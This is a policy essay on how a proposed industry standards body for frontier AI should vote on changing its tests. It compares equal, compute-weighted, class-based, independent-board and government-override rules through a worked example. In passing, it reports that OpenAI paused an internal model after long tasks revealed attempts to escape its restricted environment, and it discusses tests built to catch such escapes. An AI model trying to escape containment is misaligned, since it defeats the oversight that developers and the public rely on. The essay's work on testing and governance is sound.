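There is very little direct evidence comparing voting rules for AI protocols. Singh and colleagues studied an owner who decides alone, so their results can't show whether a ballot would have been fairer. Bucknall and colleagues compared the charters of several organisations but did not assess whether those charters led to better or safer protocols. MLPerf holds votes, but its deliberations and votes are confidential, so outsiders can't find out how often companies vote in their own interest or whether the two-thirds rule has ever saved a deceptive submission. The case for any particular rule therefore rests mostly on theory and on evidence from other industries, where voters weren't competing for a place in a ranking.

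MLCommons could supply some of the missing evidence. It runs several rounds of testing a year with much the same companies, and only some of its groups need an outside board to approve their tests. If it released the votes after each round, even without company names, researchers could compare groups with and without outside approval on how long their tests stayed useful and how often the losing side in a vote had warned of a flaw that later appeared.

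## What voting rule would suit a standards body for frontier AI?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly aim to launch their standards body by early 2027, so its founders have little time to decide how it will change its tests. The proposals behind it cover who would pay and what the body would test, but contain little about who could amend a test or by what majority.

### Hassabis's plan for an independent board

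In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US standards body funded mostly by the industry. He gave up running Google's AI work the following month and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The body would write assessment protocols for "frontier" models and carry out some of the testing with federal agencies. At first, developers would hand over models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the protocol had proved reliable, models would have to pass before release in the United States.

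Demis Hassabis's essay proposes a board with independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Independent members would hold a majority, with other seats for industry and government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter and replace any that have become too easy. But he doesn't explain who would appoint the board, whether members would have any vote, or how a developer could contest a change.

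Many of his competitors liked the plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports support from the heads of Microsoft and Block, and friendly comments from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that the plan was voluntary and asked for a clear timetable for making it mandatory. Voluntary membership also matters for voting, because a developer that loses a vote can leave.

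### What the three labs are reported to be planning

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body derived from Hassabis's idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The fullest account of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is 李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define qualifications for auditors, and work out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. Its planners hadn't decided whether it would run tests itself or who could join.

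李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. They could then have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

The labs originally wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the White House told the three labs to agree within the industry first. The present plan has no government overseer, and Stan notes that the reports don't describe any enforcement powers. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that some company representatives still hope for a link with the government later.

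None of these accounts gives a voting rule, and even a body with three members needs one. If each founder has one vote, a two-thirds threshold for amendments lets any two bind the third, while a 75% threshold gives each founder a veto. Google is a large investor in Anthropic, so OpenAI might not regard the two companies as independent if they outvoted it.

### Cohere's charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, attacked the plan in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published on 13 September. He accepts that AI needs safety rules, but calls it a cartel when a few dominant companies write them for everyone else.

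His best evidence is the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules. It published no criteria for how another firm could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. Bond issuers also paid for the ratings, and the rating firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis.

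Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere competes with the three labs and would probably have little influence over their standards. But his point about entry criteria doesn't depend on his motives. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that he told a Toronto conference that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry. His proposal addresses who should lead, but not which voting rule to use.

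### A federal agency, or three separate bodies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued for a stronger government role before his company joined the talks. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency or government-authorised private evaluators could do the testing, and the government could block a model that failed.

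Under this plan, developers would have no vote on the tests, though Amodei doesn't explain how the agency would revise them. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared such an agency to the offices that issue American driving licences and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Queues are a real risk if too few people do the testing, but this is a weaker objection to government approval of protocol changes, since there would be far fewer amendments than models.

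In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, former officials and policy specialists Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a different design. They would separate the writing of safety specifications, the building of test equipment, and the testing itself. AI companies could not fund the specifications but would pay for shared test equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. Research institutes and civil-rights groups would evaluate the models. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

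This proposal is the most careful about independence, but reserved seats can carry little influence. Two public-interest members could lose every vote on a board of 20 but often decide the result on a board of five. Nguyen and colleagues don't specify the number of seats or the majority needed for a change.

### Commitments with December deadlines

Meanwhile, in late September 2026, the White House obtained a signed four-point commitment on audits and internal controls from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

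On 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the same date they are to announce how they will monitor their models and stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

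The December announcement doesn't mention a common text, a body to maintain one, or a vote. The companies may also have to choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to define what qualifies an auditor. If it later sets a strict definition, some signatories' auditors might not qualify, which would give those signatories a reason to vote for a looser definition.

Membership will be hard to settle because each initiative has attracted a different group. In November, ten AI companies and six countries backed a declaration in Paris that commits them to common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere signed but Google and Meta did not. Cohere has therefore agreed in principle to shared standards alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it accuses of forming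 a cartel.

### How FINRA changes a rule

Hassabis and the three labs took their model from FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. FINRA's board decides most of those rules without a vote of its members, and the SEC then reviews the board's decisions. In September 2025, the board approved changes to the rules on frequent day trading (FINRA, 2025). It had earlier approved changes to arbitration procedures for submission to the SEC (FINRA, 2022).

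FINRA files a proposed change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC normally has 45 days from publication to approve the change, reject it or open a longer review, and the process can take up to 240 days. The SEC must approve a change that is consistent with the act. Some minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself.

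The SEC took 122 days to approve a by-law change that met little opposition (SEC, 2010). FINRA asked on 22 January 2010 to change the by-laws of its arbitration subsidiary, including the make-up of the subsidiary's board. The SEC published the proposal on 2 March, received one comment and approved the change on 24 May.

Members have more power over FINRA's constitution. Small, mid-size and large firms each elect some of the board's governors (SEC notice on Justia, 2010), and members also vote on the by-laws. When FINRA's predecessor merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007, its board approved the necessary by-law changes before putting them to the members (Investment Executive). The SEC later reviewed the vote and found that members had properly approved the changes (Federal Register, 2008).

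An AI body that copied all this would let developers elect a few directors and vote on by-laws, but not on technical details such as the number of attempts in a hacking test. It would also need a substitute for the SEC, which can refuse changes to FINRA's by-laws. If by-laws determine who sits on the board, and only developers vote on by-laws, the developers can abolish the independent majority whenever they like. The labs' current plan for the Standards Authority gives nobody the power to stop them.

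FINRA isn't an especially reassuring model, even though a regulator oversees it. Public governors outnumber industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually shift the board's priorities. Kahn cites a consultancy that examined the first year in which FINRA could label risky brokers as "restricted". It found at least 13 firms that deserved the label, and FINRA had applied it to none. FINRA failed to use a rule it already had, and a better voting procedure would not have fixed that.

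### Two amendments and their voters

To compare voting rules, suppose a standards body has nine developers: three leading labs, two mid-size companies and four small ones. Three of the small developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some rules also give votes to six deployers, such as banks and hospitals, and six public-interest groups.

The first amendment adds a test in which a model works alone for several days while testers watch for attempts to escape its restricted environment. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused an internal model in 2026 after long tasks revealed this kind of behaviour, which its existing tests had missed. In the example, the test costs $3 million per model, but the leading labs would pay little extra because they already do something similar.

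The second amendment drops a monthly hacking test for models used only by a developer's own staff. The leading labs have most of these models and complain that the test takes up their best engineers' time. Two small developers expect to have to run it soon and also want it dropped. The other two want to keep it because it slows down their larger rivals.

| Group | Add the long test | Drop the monthly test |
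|---|---|---|
| 3 leading labs | 3 for | 3 for |
| 2 mid-size developers | 2 for | 2 for |
| 4 small developers | 4 against | 2 for, 2 against |
| 6 deployers | 4 for, 2 against | 3 for, 3 against |
| 6 public-interest groups | 6 for | 6 against |

Assume for now that both tests catch dangers that nothing else would, so it is better to add the first and keep the second. The independent board in the fourth design has 13 members: seven experts, three people from the leading labs, one open-source representative and two government officials. Five of the seven experts judge each test correctly, the officials follow the majority of the experts, and the open-source representative opposes both amendments. The board decides by simple majority, while the other designs require two-thirds.

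| Design | Add the long test | Drop the monthly test | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for developers | 5 of 9: fails | 7 of 9: passes | Any four developers |
| Votes by computing power | 88%: passes | 94%: passes | Any two leading labs |
| Average of three classes | 74%: passes | 43%: fails | A whole class with one ally |
| Independent board | 10 of 13: passes | 5 of 13: fails | Any seven board members |
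| Equal votes with government override | Fails, but the agency can adopt it | Passes, but the agency can refuse it | The agency |

### Equal votes for developers

Equal voting gives the worst safety result in this example, because the voters reject the new test and drop the old one. They all pay for tests, and none of them votes on behalf of the people the tests protect.

This rule does address Gomez's complaint best, because the four small developers can stop the leading labs from adding a test whose main effect is to make competition expensive. Developers also understand the tests, and nine of them could hold a ballot in two weeks. The rule therefore suits technical questions on which members' interests don't differ much, such as the format for reporting results.

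The failed amendment would also be easy to pass, because it needs only one more vote. If the leading labs paid for shared testing equipment, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, a small developer might pay $300,000 instead of $3 million and vote for it. The threat of a veto would then have led to a cheaper test. But no similar bargain protects the monthly test, because the people who benefit from it have no votes to trade.

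### Votes by computing power or revenue

Suppose the three leading labs have 30%, 25% and 20% of the nine developers' computing power, the two mid-size companies have 7% and 6%, and the four small developers have 3% each. The leading labs hold 75% of the votes and can pass any amendment they agree on, even if the other six developers all vote against it.

The case for this rule is that the most dangerous models will probably come from the companies with the most computing power. Those companies know the most about such models, would pay for most of the body's work, and could make the body irrelevant by leaving. They can also act quickly, because nobody can delay a costly new test that they want. That speed may save lives when a danger appears suddenly.

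However, they can drop a test just as quickly, and then a body that weights votes this way is hard to distinguish from the cartel Gomez describes. Weighting by computing power would also penalize labs for slowing down. Hassabis suggests that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. If the largest lab responded by halving its computing power and the others did nothing, its share of the votes would fall from 30% to 18%, and the labs that ignored the request would have more influence over the next one.

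Weighting votes by revenue avoids that problem but is unfair to open-weight developers. A company that gives its model away may have millions of users and almost no sales, so it would have few votes on tests that could determine whether it may release its next model.

### Classes that include deployers and the public

If developers, deployers and public-interest groups each hold a third of the votes, the body makes the better decision on both amendments. This split also follows the advice to reserve seats for outsiders, and foreign governments would find the resulting standard easier to accept than one that three American companies wrote.

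Small developers lose their veto over the long test, but they can look for allies. For instance, hospitals that run open-weight models on their own computers may share their concern about cost. Such an alliance would not help them under the computing-power rule.

The weak point is that deployers may not be independent of the labs. A bank that relies on a leading lab's model, for example, may not want to vote against its supplier. If all six deployers backed the labs on dropping the monthly test, the average would rise from 43% to 59%, still short of two-thirds. The labs would also need the support of two of the six public-interest groups, which would raise the average to 70%. Because these groups' votes could decide the outcome, their funding matters, and Nguyen and colleagues' ban on industry money for writing specifications should extend to the groups that vote on them.

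Class voting is slower and demands more expertise from outsiders. Twenty-one members could perhaps finish a month of comments and a week of voting within a quarter if they started with a good draft. But a body can't show every member the secret test questions, and a small charity may struggle to judge a week-long experiment with AI agents. Classes can also stay nearly empty, as happened with electricity users at NERC.

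### An independent board with member comment

The board reaches the same two decisions as the classes, but for a different reason. Suppose both tests were useless. Most members in the first three designs vote according to whether they would pay for a test or expect it to protect them, so they would probably vote as before. The class system would then add the long test and keep the monthly one, though neither works. On the board, five of the seven experts would oppose the long test and support dropping the monthly one, and the officials would follow them. The long test would fail with 5 votes of 13, and the motion to drop the monthly test would pass with 10.

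The board does well partly because the example assumes good experts. If each judges independently and is right 70% of the time, the majority of the seven is right 87% of the time. Experts who get their research money or their next job from the same few labs are less independent, and their mistakes will tend to favour those labs.

Small changes in membership can reverse a decision. The proposal to drop the useful monthly test fails by 5 votes to 8. If two experts switch sides, the experts favour dropping it by 4 to 3, the officials follow, and the proposal passes by 9 to 4. A lab could therefore get the test dropped by influencing two appointments, without controlling the board.

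There are also few people who understand frontier models and have no connection with the companies that build them. Asianet Newsable reports that possible scientific advisers to the Standards Authority include Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Such a person may be an excellent adviser, but the body would have to decide whether to count them as independent.

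A small board can keep test questions secret, meet every month and replace a test before it becomes too easy. Members can inform it about costs through their comments. But one seat of 13 gives open-weight developers little protection. The board should have to publish a reasoned reply to their objections and explain how a proposed test would work on a model that anyone can modify after release.

### A member vote with government override

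If the agency can override the equal vote, it can adopt the long test that four small developers blocked and stop seven developers from dropping the monthly test. Companies still contribute their knowledge and draft most of the text. They also have a reason to compromise, as the power companies did when a federal regulator could impose a rule.

This works only if the agency is competent and willing to act. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director in July after about three months, and some of the Standards Authority's planners doubt that the centre has enough resources. The SEC has long experience of overseeing FINRA but little of testing AI models. An agency that can't evaluate the long test will probably accept the members' decision or rely on advice from the largest labs.

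A government can also use such a power badly. According to Axios, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most capable models overnight in June, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Amodei wants limits on the government's power to block models, including protection against political favouritism. A power to override a ballot needs similar limits, such as a deadline, published reasons and a right of appeal. Without a deadline, the agency could leave an amendment undecided for months, and small developers would find it hardest to plan for the result.

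Amendments can take too long even when everyone acts in good faith. One that took 122 days, as FINRA's did in 2010, would be too late for Hassabis's quarterly updates. The agency could instead approve the general method in advance, such as letting testers run a model for up to a week, and allow the standards body to change the tasks without further approval.

### Who counts as a frontier lab?

Under Hassabis's plan, a developer becomes a "frontier lab" when its model scores above a certain level on tests the body chooses. If only frontier labs can vote, changing that cutoff also changes the electorate.

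The five larger developers in the example could use this to get around the small developers' veto without breaking any rules. They first propose raising the cutoff so that the four small developers no longer count as frontier labs. All nine vote for it, because the small developers are glad to be exempt. The remaining five then vote unanimously to add the long test. A few months later they vote unanimously to lower the cutoff again, and the small developers have to take a test they would have blocked.

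A body could prevent this by giving a vote on the cutoff to every developer whose status has changed in the past two years or would change under the proposal. It should also publish its criteria for joining, which would address the problem Gomez identified in the 1975 credit-rating rules. Whether foreign developers should have a vote is a harder question. Hassabis wants the tests to cover frontier models from any country, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he doesn't explain how a US body would make Chinese developers submit to them. A Chinese company might be more willing if it had a vote, but the US government would be less likely to trust a body that gave it one.

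### A board for the tests, members for the by-laws

An independent board is probably the best choice for amending the tests themselves. It can work at the speed Hassabis has in mind, and most of its votes belong to people who neither pay for the tests nor sell the models. Class voting shares the second advantage, but it is slower and requires outsiders to have more technical knowledge. The board's main weakness is that somebody has to choose its independent members and protect them from pressure.

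The developers could elect the three industry members, with one vote per developer, so that the leading labs didn't automatically fill all three seats. Deployers and public-interest groups could nominate the experts, who would serve a single fixed term and disclose their income from AI companies. Dropping a test should take a larger majority than adding one. If it took ten of the 13 votes, the labs and the officials together would still need five of the seven experts. In the example, the labs could then no longer drop a useful test by winning over two experts, but the board could still remove a useless one.

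By-laws need a different procedure, because they determine who sits on the board. Changing them could require a majority in each of the three classes, which would stop developers from abolishing the independent seats on their own. This would be slow, but by-laws shouldn't need to change often. If Congress later created an overseer, it could oversee the body as the SEC oversees FINRA, and the classes could keep their vote.

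The three labs would give up much control under this arrangement and may refuse. They have some reason to accept it, since governments and customers will have little use for a certificate that the labs in effect award themselves. They would also find it easier to agree before the launch than afterwards. Once developers hold all the votes on the by-laws, anyone who wants to give votes to a hospital or a consumer group will need the developers' permission.
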